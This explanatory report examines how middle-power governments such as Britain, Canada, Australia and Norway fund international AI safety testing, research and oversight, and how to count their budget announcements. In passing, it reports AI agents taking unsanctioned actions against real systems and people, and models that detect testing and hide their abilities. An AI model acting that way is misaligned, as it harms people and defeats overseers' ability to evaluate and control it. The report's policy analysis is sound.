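# How middle-power governments fund international AI safety work

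## Who the middle powers are and what they could pay for

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a middle power is a state that has money, expertise or diplomatic influence in AI but not the companies that build the most capable models. The United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea are common examples, and writers often include the European Union too. International AI safety work means research, testing, standards, scientific assessment or oversight that aims to reduce severe risks from the most capable models and whose results benefit more than one country. Middle-power governments already pay for some of this work. An official or advocate who wants them to pay for more will deal with budgets and ministries at least as much as with AI.

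"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The declaration from the AI Safety Summit (2023), which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park, uses the term this way and warns that such models could do great harm if people misuse them on purpose or fail to keep them doing what was intended. Most of these models come from the United States and China. According to *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, the two countries host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. In 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models, against 13 from the rest of the world combined.

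### Which countries count

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. They usually consider material and military strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions and how a country's own diplomats describe it, and a country can qualify on some of these measures but not others. AI policy writers use the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China.

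Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, set out this history and then change the definition again. They point out that a test of economic advancement leaves out countries whose AI rules matter for other reasons, such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members. They therefore define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate models at the point of development, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy them there.

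A country meets the "no frontier developer" criterion if no company headquartered there has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's 2025 frontier AI law. France and Canada come closest to failing because they are home to Mistral AI and Cohere, which train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below the threshold as of July 2026.

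The resulting sample of twenty is Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Other lists are shorter and lean towards richer countries. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals from a grant-maker, lists the UK, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and blocs like the EU. ECFR names the EU, Australia, the UK, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the EU appear on all three lists.

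Norway appears on none of these lists. Yet in September 2026 its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the president of Finland launched a call for international control of frontier AI. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes all the signatories, from Australia and Canada to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as "arguably" middle powers. A report on funding loses more from Norway's omission than it gains from Peru's inclusion on one list. Schwab and colleagues wanted countries whose laws were worth comparing, which suits a study of regulation but is a poor way to find donors. A looser definition works better here, covering any state, or the EU as a bloc, that has real wealth, expertise or diplomatic weight in AI but lacks the frontier industry of the United States or China. Some cases remain unclear under this definition, but that matters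 little because a government's treasury will decide what it can afford whether or not the country counts as a middle power.

Politicians use the label too. In April 2026 the UK's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She added that this should not be seen as weakening the relationship with the United States.

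### What an AI safety institute does

Most of the relevant expertise inside these governments is in AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. Many no longer use that name. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), France's is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A search of budget documents for "safety" will therefore miss some of them.

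The British institute, for example, has voluntary agreements with the major developers, which give it models before their release. Its scientists measure what a model can do, look for dangerous abilities and test whether the safeguards hold. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments took notice. Schwab and colleagues report that in July the institute recorded nineteen events in ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

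An institute of this sort can find a problem but usually cannot order anyone to fix it. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample has the power to act on its findings, and that no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Some institutes prefer not to have such powers. Myuhng-Joo Kim, who heads South Korea's institute, says it sees itself "not as a regulator but as a sherpa".

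A larger budget pays for scientists and computing time, but an institute's access to models depends on the companies that make them and on the US government. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that in September 2026 Britain's AISI published a letter which said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. There were also reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

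### How the institutes spread

Britain set up the first AI safety institute around the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and other countries soon followed. In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to develop tests together and planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, as ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* (2024) reported. That May, the countries at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) declared their support for creating or expanding such institutes and for networks between them.

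The network followed in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany takes part only through the EU. Norway and Switzerland do not take part, though Norway agreed in November 2026 to exchange testing practice directly with the United Kingdom.

The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the announcement from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), presents the change as a reflection of evolving priorities. The new name describes the work more exactly. Members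 compare ways of testing models, run technical workshops, publish on open questions and try to agree on common methods. The network's announcements do not mention any pooling of budgets, and the members do not all want the same thing from it. After the San Diego meeting, NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, said that its centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

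Pairs of institutes have also signed their own agreements. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* covers shared findings, joint research and possible staff exchanges. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) promises an exchange of tools, methods and evaluations, and joint support for standards that work across borders. Neither announcement specifies an amount of funding.

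### Public goods and free-riding

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice in testing AI models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the contents. An evaluator first defines what the test should find out and picks benchmarks that fit. The evaluator then fixes the settings and scoring rules so that results can be compared, and tries to draw out the model's real ability, since a badly prompted model looks weaker than it is. The last steps involve logs and a search for errors.

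The guide is a public good, which means it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. The institutes spent staff time on it, and a ministry in Lima or Oslo can now use it for free without leaving less of it for Canada. That ministry is free-riding, or enjoying a public good while others pay for it. Free-riders do some good in this case, because a testing method becomes more useful as more people adopt it and their results become comparable. The difficulty arises before the guide exists, when every government waits for another to write it.

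Much of what an institute produces is not a public good in this sense. In a paper for the network, the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible about how evaluators test, but would withhold datasets on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons, and details of ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Such information may go to a few trusted allies or to nobody. A government that funds testing at home may therefore benefit the whole world, a few partners or only itself, and its budget total will not show which.

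### Four kinds of work a government can pay for

**National testing whose results other countries can use** is the easiest option to start, because it needs no treaty and the money goes to a domestic institute with domestic staff. Sharing the results makes the work international, but a finance ministry under pressure can cut the sharing while leaving the institute's budget intact. Sharing matters most to governments that cannot afford to test everything themselves. The French institute's paper for the network recommends that evaluators with little money first ask what decision a test will inform, then begin with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worth the cost.

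In **joint research**, scientists in several countries work on unsolved problems, such as how to test a model that can detect that it is being tested and may hide what it can do. Singapore has tried to supply a common list of such problems. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote up the result of a meeting it organised in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese companies. They group the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures. They argue that countries should work together because rivals can share much of this research with little or no loss of competitive advantage, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. The argument is convincing for methods of filtering weapons-related material out of training data, for example, but weaker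 for offensive cyber tests, because a better measure of what an attacker could do is also of some use to attackers.

In a **scientific assessment**, experts read the evidence and tell governments what it supports, so that each government doesn't have to do this by itself. Once published, an assessment is about as close to a pure public good as anything in this field. The two existing efforts are the International AI Safety Report, which Singapore's research agenda is meant to complement, and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The UN panel warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and in September it issued a brief on safety and the loss of human control. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes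 global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), so a government could help by lending experts as well as by giving money.

No **international oversight body** exists for frontier AI. Norway and Finland launched a call, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), that asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission had signed it at the launch. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call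 is not binding, does not create an agency and does not specify the thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. For now, a willing government could pay only for preparation, meaning diplomats' time and research into how one state might check another's claims about its models.

### Full cost, partial benefit

Middle powers have good reason to want all of this. They are exposed to risks from models made by companies that, as Schwab and colleagues put it, they can neither license nor tax. They also have something to contribute. Astralis Foundation lists their place in the supply chains for chips and robots, their capital, their skill at convening rivals and their scientific talent. The alternative of acting alone looks weak. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that when risks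 cross borders, a government may be unable to keep its own citizens safe unless it cooperates with others.

A hypothetical example shows why countries may not fund work even when its total benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose a new testing method costs $10 million to develop and is worth $3 million to each of ten countries, or $30 million in total. A country that paid for the method alone would lose $7 million, so none does. If all ten split the bill, each pays $1 million and receives $3 million in benefits. But any one country could drop out, save its $1 million and still receive the full benefit, as long as the others still fund the method. Each treasury can reason this way without ill will, and the method is then never developed, even though all ten countries would have benefited.

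In practice, a country that pays also gets trained staff, early knowledge of what a model can do, and standing with other governments, none of which it has to share. Several governments wanted to learn from Britain's institute after its Mythos tests. But the decision to pay is also harder in practice, because nobody knows the benefit in advance, while the cost appears in next year's budget.

The policy writer Anton Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, thinks middle powers have little hope of constraining how American companies develop AI and can more realistically govern how people use it at home. If he is right, the $3 million in the example is too high, at least for work that only helps if a foreign developer changes its behaviour.

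Ministers keep describing the problem in terms that give a foreign ministry a reason to join in but can also give a finance ministry a reason to wait until the others have paid. "No country can tackle that alone," Narayan said when he signed the agreement with Australia. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the Paris call of November 2026, which six governments and ten AI companies backed, makes the same point about every state, company and international organisation.

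## What governments have committed so far, and how to count it

Norway and the United Kingdom agreed to exchange testing practice in a statement of intent that their ministers for AI signed in Oslo on 12 November 2026. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains no sum and makes all the cooperation subject to each side's "available resources". A tally of public money for AI safety could therefore list the agreement, but without an amount.

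Other announcements do come with a number, but the number is often hard to compare with anything else. Five questions help:

1. Is it new money, meaning money that was in no earlier budget or announcement?
2. Over how many years will the government spend it?
3. Who receives it?
4. What share of it serves other countries?
5. Is it cash, or is it a contribution in kind, such as staff time, computing time or access to models?

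### The UK-Norway statement

Kanishka Narayan and his Norwegian counterpart, Torgeir Micaelsen, agreed to explore six areas. Most have little to do with AI safety. They include computing infrastructure, defence, research policy and the overlap between AI and fields such as quantum technology. In one area, Britain's AISI and AI Norway, its counterpart under the agreement, are to share good practice on security, testing and evaluation and exchange knowledge of what advanced systems can do. Another area is dialogue on international AI governance.

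The ministers committed no new money or grants, and everything either side has offered on testing is in kind. The staff of AISI and AI Norway will presumably do the work on their existing budgets. The ministers set no time period, but they agreed to stay in regular contact. The results will serve both countries, and others if the institutes publish them.

The text creates no legal rights or obligations, and the phrase about available resources allows either institute to do less when money is short without breaking a promise. The cooperation can still be valuable. If two specialists on each side worked on it full-time, each costing £150,000 a year with overheads, it would use £600,000 of staff time a year. But those four people would otherwise have been doing other work, so unless the two governments pay for replacements, the exchange should still be entered in the spreadsheet as zero new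 money.

Norway has a chance to add funding when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports Micaelsen's announcement that the safety of the most advanced AI models will be Norway's main priority as chair, but mentions no sum. An advocate in Oslo can now point to two public commitments and reasonably ask the ministry which budget line will pay for them.

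### Announcements that do contain a number

In June 2025 the British government finished a Spending Review, in which the Treasury divides several years of money between departments. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that £240 million of the settlement for the science department, DSIT, would go to AISI, as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. In October DSIT's press release *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* listed the same £240 million and explained that it came from the Spending Review. A reader who counted both announcements as new money would have recorded £480 million.

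The £240 million described as a "boost" gives the institute 9% less cash per year than it received for 2025/26. In April 2025, DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for that financial year. The £240 million covers the following four years, at £60 million a year. The department's research budget as a whole was growing in real terms.

Mistaking a multi-year total for an annual amount can cause a much larger error. Australia set aside A$29.8 million over four years from 2025-26 for a new AI Safety Institute, followed by A$7.9 million a year from 2029-30, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*, published on the Australian parliament's website. *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m*, an article on the technology news site iTnews, reported the same allocation as just under A$30 million *a year* for four years,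 or four times as much. The article's own figures make this doubtful, because a government rarely plans to run an institute on A$30 million a year and then cut it to A$7.9 million in year five.

Who receives the money matters most when a government announces a package. In October 2026 the British government put together a set of AI measures worth more than £700 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, the trade body for the British technology industry. About £415 million of that was for "AI security". AISI gets £120 million of this, and the rest goes to biosecurity (£165 million), a centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities (£70 million) and the first phase of a national cyber defence system (£60 million). Most of these other projects use AI to defend Britain against hackers and pathogens, and do little to establish whether the AI itself is safe. Counting the full £415 million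 as AI safety funding would therefore give a figure more than three times too high.

The biosecurity item also shows how cash and in-kind contributions get mixed. Paul's *UK to build £300m AI 'biosecurity lab' to defend against future pandemics* describes a laboratory with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from two American AI companies. The companies' share is in kind. According to a government paper reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Credits let the laboratory use a company's models without paying, but they can't cover salaries or buy laboratory equipment. If the company values its credits at the usual selling price, they cost it less than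 the stated sum. The words "up to" also mean the final amount could be lower. The cautious entry is £100 million in cash, with a note about the credits.

Some in-kind contributions have no price. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An institute can't buy that access elsewhere, and it doesn't appear in any budget.

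Currency mix-ups cause smaller errors. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report, gives all the British sums in euros. They should be in pounds, because the first is converted to $134 million, which is correct for £100 million. A harder case is *AI on a budget*, a June 2026 report by the Australian news agency AAP, which gave the British institute's annual budget as $120 million. In Australian dollars that is roughly £60 million, which matches the official plan. Four months later the Treasury announced £120 million for the same institute, in addition to the plan.

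### What the institutes get

The table below uses official figures. The amounts per head assume populations of about 70 million for the United Kingdom and 28 million for Australia.

| Government | Total | Years | Per year | Per head, per year | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, AISI, existing plan | £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m | 86p | DSIT, October 2025 |
| UK, AISI, addition | £120m | not given with the figure | £30m if spread over the same four years | 43p on that assumption | HM Treasury, October 2026 |
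| Australia, AI Safety Institute | A$29.8m | 2025-26 to 2028-29, then A$7.9m a year | A$7.45m on average | 27 Australian cents | Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025-26 mid-year budget update |
| Canada | not found here | | | | |
| Singapore | not found here | | | | |
| EU AI Office | not found here | | | | |
| Japan | not found here | | | | |
| South Korea | not found here | | | | |
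| France | not found here | | | | |
| Germany | not found here | | | | |
| India | not found here | | | | |
| Norway | not found here | | | | |

An empty row does not mean that the government has published nothing. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), a comparison by the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, shows that Canada, Singapore and the EU had announced money for their institutes by September 2024. France and Japan had not, and South Korea and Australia were still planning theirs. The comparison is too old to supply current figures, but it shows how much such rankings can depend on an assumption. Nobody had specified a period for the EU's initial budget, so the group assumed five years. If the true period had been two years, the EU's annual figure would have been two and a half times as high.

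Australia pays about 13p per head, at roughly two Australian dollars to the pound, against Britain's 86p, before the October 2026 addition. David Pocock, an independent senator, raised the gap with Britain and Canada at a hearing in June 2026. AAP reported that the Australian institute had only A$3.5 million for its first financial year, which leaves an average of about A$8.8 million for each of the next three. Quoting the four-year average therefore overstates the first year's funding and understates what comes after.

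Britain has committed far more than Australia, but Australia's arrangement has the advantage of ongoing funding, which the per-head comparison doesn't show. Australia's A$7.9 million a year from 2029-30 continues until a government decides to stop it, whereas Britain's plan ends in March 2030 and its institute will need a new decision to get any money after that.

### The British institute since 2023

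Britain's is the longest series, and most of the counting problems appear in it somewhere.

| Announced | Amount | What it covers | New money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100m | The taskforce that became the institute in November 2023 | Yes |
| April 2025 | £66m | 2025/26 | DSIT called it "continued investment" |
| June 2025 | £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Yes |
| October 2025 | £240m | The same four years, now split by year | No |
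| October 2026 | £120m | No period given with the figure | Yes, according to the Treasury |

The column adds up to £766 million, or £526 million without the repeated £240 million. The lower figure covers everything from the first taskforce to March 2030, but it is a total of announcements, and the institute's actual spending could differ.

The institute's stated purpose changed along with its name. In a February letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, explained that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or to carry out cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The funding line continued across the change, but later spending may not have paid for quite the same kind of work as earlier spending.

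The yearly split first appeared in the research plans that DSIT (2025) published in October, where a footnote describes £60 million a year as enough to "maintain current operations". The department was therefore planning for an institute of constant size while the models it tests were improving quickly. The figure stays the same in cash until 2029/30, so if prices rise 2% a year, the last £60 million will be worth about £56.5 million at 2026/27 prices. The institute's £240 million is 0.4% of the department's £58.5 billion research budget for the period, so the Treasury could double it without much effect on the total.

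The October 2026 money changes this outlook, though by how much in any one year is unclear. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the £120 million for AISI as "additional", to pay for testing, research and technical standards. This is a 50% increase on the £240 million in AISI's existing four-year plan. The Treasury did not say what period the new money covers, although it gave a three-year period for another item in the same announcement, £23 million for an institute that studies the economics of AI. If the £120 million covers all four years of the existing plan, AISI gets £90 million a year. If it covers only the last three, the budget rises to £100 million a year from 2027/28. If AISI had to spend it all in one year, that year's budget would triple to £180 million and then fall back to £60 million, which would make staffing difficult.

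There is reasonable evidence that the £120 million is new. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that the chancellor, John Healey, included it in the Budget itself, four days after the Treasury's announcement. techUK, which had lobbied for more money for the institute, described the Budget as providing new money for AI security but repackaging existing money for quantum technology. techUK was claiming a win, so it had some reason to describe the AI security money generously, but its comment on quantum funding suggests it was at least checking for repackaging. The next official table of allocations will be the firmest test. If it still shows £60 million for the institute, the extra money has gone somewhere else or has not arrived.

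Even an official table shows planned spending. DSIT warned that its figures were a guide and might not match the outturn, the amount a department has spent by the end of the year. It also reserved the right to move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend and reduce funding for work that isn't delivering. A new institute that struggles to hire could lose money this way without any minister announcing a cut.

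The budget series will become harder to follow because a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade is replacing the department that published it. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that members of the House of Lords had asked what would happen to science and technology funding during the change. One member, Lionel Tarassenko, expected the reorganisation to take twelve months, "an eternity in AI", and asked for reassurance that the institute could keep up its momentum. Anyone tracking the budget will need to find the old line in the new department's accounts and check that it covers the same activities.

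### A cautious total

The firm part of the total for these eleven budgets is only about £64 million a year, made up of £60 million from Britain's existing plan and an average of a little under £4 million from Australia's. The October 2026 addition would raise this to £94–104 million a year if the British government spreads it over three or four years.

The other nine budgets could add anything from nothing to a large sum. If they average £10 million a year each, which is a guess and more than twice what Australia pays, the total would be between £184 million and £194 million. That is around $250 million at the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million. Reid describes AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models. This suggests that no other country is spending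 on the British scale, but another agency could spend several times £10 million and still have a smaller budget than AISI.

Published plans therefore total at least £64 million a year. The total is probably £95 million or more with the British addition, and perhaps £200 million with the other governments included. The highest figure is about three times the lowest, mostly because of missing budgets, so looking up the nine missing budgets would improve the estimate far more than refining the exchange rates.

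Three decisions about what to include can also move the total:

- **Related British programmes.** The October 2026 Budget had £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. That is close to AI safety by most definitions, and a broad count should include it. An older case is the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which started in 2024 with £8.22 million of government money, as Sims reported. Its partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and two universities, so parts of its work could turn up in several budgets.
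- **Grants that an institute gives out.** In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund under AISI for research on AI security. The money probably comes out of the institute's own budget, and adding it to the £66 million for that year would then count it twice.
- **The European Union.** If Germany pays a euro into the EU budget and the AI Office spends it, the euro belongs in one row. The AI Office also enforces the EU's AI law, so only part of its budget would be for the kind of testing that AISI does.

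A strict count gives £120 million, while a generous one gives £615 million by including the whole £415 million for AI security from October 2026 and £200 million in company credits. Official documents support every item in both counts, so a total is of little use to a finance ministry without a list of what it includes.

### How much of it crosses a border

Hardly any of the money in these budgets visibly leaves the country that raised it. The clearest British example of money that could go abroad is the £5 million Challenge Fund, which Raywood reported was open to researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world. If half of the fund went abroad over two years, that would be £1.25 million a year, about 2% of the institute's budget. If all of it went abroad in a single year, the share would be nearly 8%.

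Staff time comes on top of this. In its July 2026 annual report, DSIT (2026) counted more than 100 technical staff at the institute. Nobody has published how many of them work on the international network or on agreements with countries such as Australia and Norway. If the equivalent of five full-time staff do this work, then about 5% of the institute's effort, or £3 million a year, goes into direct cooperation.

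Together these guesses give a little over £4 million a year, or 7% of the British plan. The highest estimate, which assumes that all the grants go abroad in one year, is about £8 million, or 12% of the 2025/26 budget. These figures leave out the Alignment Project, a larger grant programme that the institute runs with outside funders, and including it would raise them. But even if the true figure were double the highest estimate, about three-quarters of the money would stay in Britain. There is no sign yet of any cross-border spending by Australia. iTnews described the new institute's task as working with regulators to prepare Australian industry for AI, which is domestic work.

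Of the £64 million a year in published plans, roughly £4 million goes abroad as grants or pays for staff time spent on international cooperation. This rough estimate rests on assumptions about where the grants went and what the staff do. AISI could replace it with an actual figure by publishing a single table showing both.

Many more countries benefit from this work than receive money for it. AISI wrote Inspect, a software platform for testing AI models, and released it as open source. DSIT's annual report calls Inspect "an international reference point for AI evaluations". The department is judging its own product, but free software for a common task does tend to spread. The spending on Inspect may all have gone to people in London, in which case a count of cross-border payments would miss it. If a third of the institute's budget goes into tools, methods and findings that it publishes, £20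 million a year of British money serves other countries, but there is no official breakdown to check that against.

The government's descriptions of its spending don't show what share serves other countries. When DSIT allocated the £66 million in April 2025, it gave the institute's mission as equipping "governments", in the plural, with a scientific understanding of the risks, although most of that budget stays in Britain. A month earlier, the government had presented the Challenge Fund as a way to strengthen UK defences, although foreign researchers could apply for its grants. To work out the share that serves other countries, an official has to ask what the institute publishes, who uses it and what other governments would lose if the money stopped.

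## How much room debt, defence, aid and national AI programmes leave

Canada's November 2026 budget includes C$6.2 million over four years for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international forum on responsible AI, according to *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a budget guide by the law firm Gowling WLG. Western Standard's *Budget 2026 projects $62B deficit, $142B in spending* (2026) puts interest on the federal debt at C$60.2 billion for 2026-27. The partnership's average annual funding of C$1.55 million equals about 14 minutes of that interest.

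Finance ministries often turn down requests for sums this small, even though figures like these suggest that a rich country could multiply its spending on international AI safety work with little effect on its overall budget. They refuse because of the limits governments set on their own borrowing, the other claims that take priority, and the part of the budget the money would have to come from.

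### Fiscal rules and two kinds of spending

A fiscal rule is a limit a government sets on its own deficit, debt or spending. Room in the budget is how much the government can add to its spending without breaking that rule or cutting something else.

Many fiscal rules treat day-to-day spending more strictly than capital spending. Day-to-day spending pays for things the government uses up within the year, such as salaries, rent and most grants. Capital spending pays for things that last, such as buildings, ships and computers. The usual argument is that future taxpayers can fairly help to pay for a bridge because they will benefit from it, but they get nothing from last year's salaries.

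Canada adopted this split in November 2025, according to the Government of Nova Scotia's *Federal Budget 2026-27* (2025). In the Department of Finance Canada's *Cover letter by Prime Minister and Finance Minister* (2026), Mark Carney and François-Philippe Champagne promise to balance the operating budget next year, one year early, but they do not promise to balance the budget as a whole. Western Standard reports a total deficit of C$62.3 billion for 2026-27 and C$52.9 billion for 2030-31. The opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, says the government is dividing its spending between "three different credit cards". The research organisation Signal49 also found the rules loose. Its *Federal Spring Economic Update 2026* (2026) notes that federal debt rises from 40.7% of GDP in 2024-25 to 41.6% in 2030-31.

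The Canadian rule therefore does little to limit total borrowing, but it affects what the government borrows for. A supercomputer counts as capital spending, whereas an AI safety institute spends mostly on staff, so most of its costs fall under the operating budget, which has to balance. The finance department may view a C$20 million request for computers quite differently from a request for the same amount to employ the scientists who would use them.

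Other countries draw the line elsewhere:

- **Britain** also has a rule that aims to cover day-to-day spending from revenue while allowing borrowing for investment. But it counts research and development as capital, and the AI Security Institute's money appears in the science department's research plans. The salary of a model tester in London may therefore count as investment when the same salary in Ottawa does not.
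- **Germany's** constitution limits the federal government's structural deficit, meaning the deficit after adjusting for the economic cycle, to 0.35% of GDP. In March 2025 parliament exempted defence spending above 1% of GDP, and the exemption also covers civil protection, the intelligence services and the security of information systems. A programme that tests whether AI models can hack into power stations might qualify. Research on how to keep AI systems under human control would have a harder time.
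- **Norway** has an oil fund worth around $2 trillion, and its rule lets the government spend about 3% of the fund a year on average. The rule exists to stop oil money from overheating the economy, so Norway can afford far more than it allows itself to spend.

An advocate should find out which side of the line a request falls on before arguing about its size.

### Defence, interest and aid

Defence is the largest new claim on most of these budgets. At The Hague in June 2025, NATO's members agreed to spend 5% of GDP on defence and security by 2035. At least 3.5% of GDP is for armed forces and other core defence needs, and up to 1.5% can go to related areas, including protecting networks and critical infrastructure, civil preparedness and innovation. Some AI security work could plausibly count towards the 1.5%, so defence spending could fund that work instead of competing with it for money,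 but each government would have to make that case to its allies.

Canada's defence spending reached 2% of GDP in 2025-26, and the country has a funded plan to reach 4% within this decade, according to Department of Finance Canada's *A safe and sovereign Canada* (2026). *The Spring Economic Update* (Kavcic, 2026) puts the deficit at C$65.3 billion, or 1.9% of GDP, so one percentage point is worth about C$34 billion. Going from 2% to 4% would cost nearly C$70 billion a year at today's prices, more than Canada now pays in debt interest. Germany plans to reach 3.5% by 2029. Japan is outside NATO but has brought forward its own 2% target.

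Debt interest is the hardest part of a budget to cut, because a government that doesn't pay it defaults. Canada's interest bill will rise from C$60.2 billion to C$85.5 billion a year by 2030-31, and the increase alone is more than nine times the size of the strategy meant to pay for Canadian AI. HeadTopics' *Carney government tables budget with $142.1B new spending and $62.3B deficit* (2026) reports that interest takes about 10 cents of every tax dollar and already exceeds the C$57.4 billion the federal government sends to the provinces for health care. Champagne replied that the charges are still low by historical standards. Don Drummond, an economist at Queen's University, thinks the growing burden will limit what later governments can do. Both can be right, since a country can afford its interest bill and still have less left for everything else. Britain pays over £100 billion a year in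 interest.

Foreign aid has been among the first budgets cut. In February 2025 the British government announced that it would reduce aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. In an economy of roughly £3 trillion, that saves about £6 billion a year, or a hundred times the £60 million a year in the AI Security Institute's existing plan. Germany has also cut its development ministry's budget. Global News' *Carney promised spending cuts — but not all cuts are equal* (2026) found that Canada's plans for 2026-27 favoured defence and capital investment at the expense of some science and foreign aid.

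These cuts leave foreign ministries, which often pay for international bodies, with less money and more disappointed partners. Advocates also can't easily relabel AI safety spending as aid, because the OECD counts spending as aid only if its main purpose is the economic development and welfare of developing countries. Helping Kenya's institute test models might qualify, but paying for tests in London or Montréal would not.

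### Sovereign AI

AI safety's closest competitor for funding is often sovereign AI, meaning computing capacity, models and companies that a state controls or can rely on without foreign permission. The same ministry usually funds both, and sometimes announces them together.

Canada's AI strategy commits far more money to computing capacity than to safety. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published by the industry department, ISED, in June 2026, promises C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It also promises to continue more than C$2 billion of existing investment in computing capacity and to build a public supercomputer. Mondaq's *Canada Launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026) puts the money available for the supercomputer at up to C$890 million over seven years, or about C$127 million a year.

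Some of the money announced for national AI programmes is not new. The Government of Canada's *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage*, a briefing note for ministers, mentions C$925.6 million over five years for public computing infrastructure in the 2025 budget, but C$800 million of that was already provisioned, so only C$125.6 million was added. Sovereign AI announcements need the same scrutiny as safety announcements, because comparing a headline total for one with new money for the other is misleading.

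South Korea's government proposed spending about 10 trillion won (around $7 billion) on AI in 2026, roughly three times the previous year's amount.

Spending on national AI programmes can sometimes support safety work. A safety institute needs computing power, and a government that owns a supercomputer can reserve time on it for testing. This takes an explicit agreement, because companies and university researchers will want to use the same machine. A domestic model company could also give the institute the kind of access that foreign developers may withdraw.

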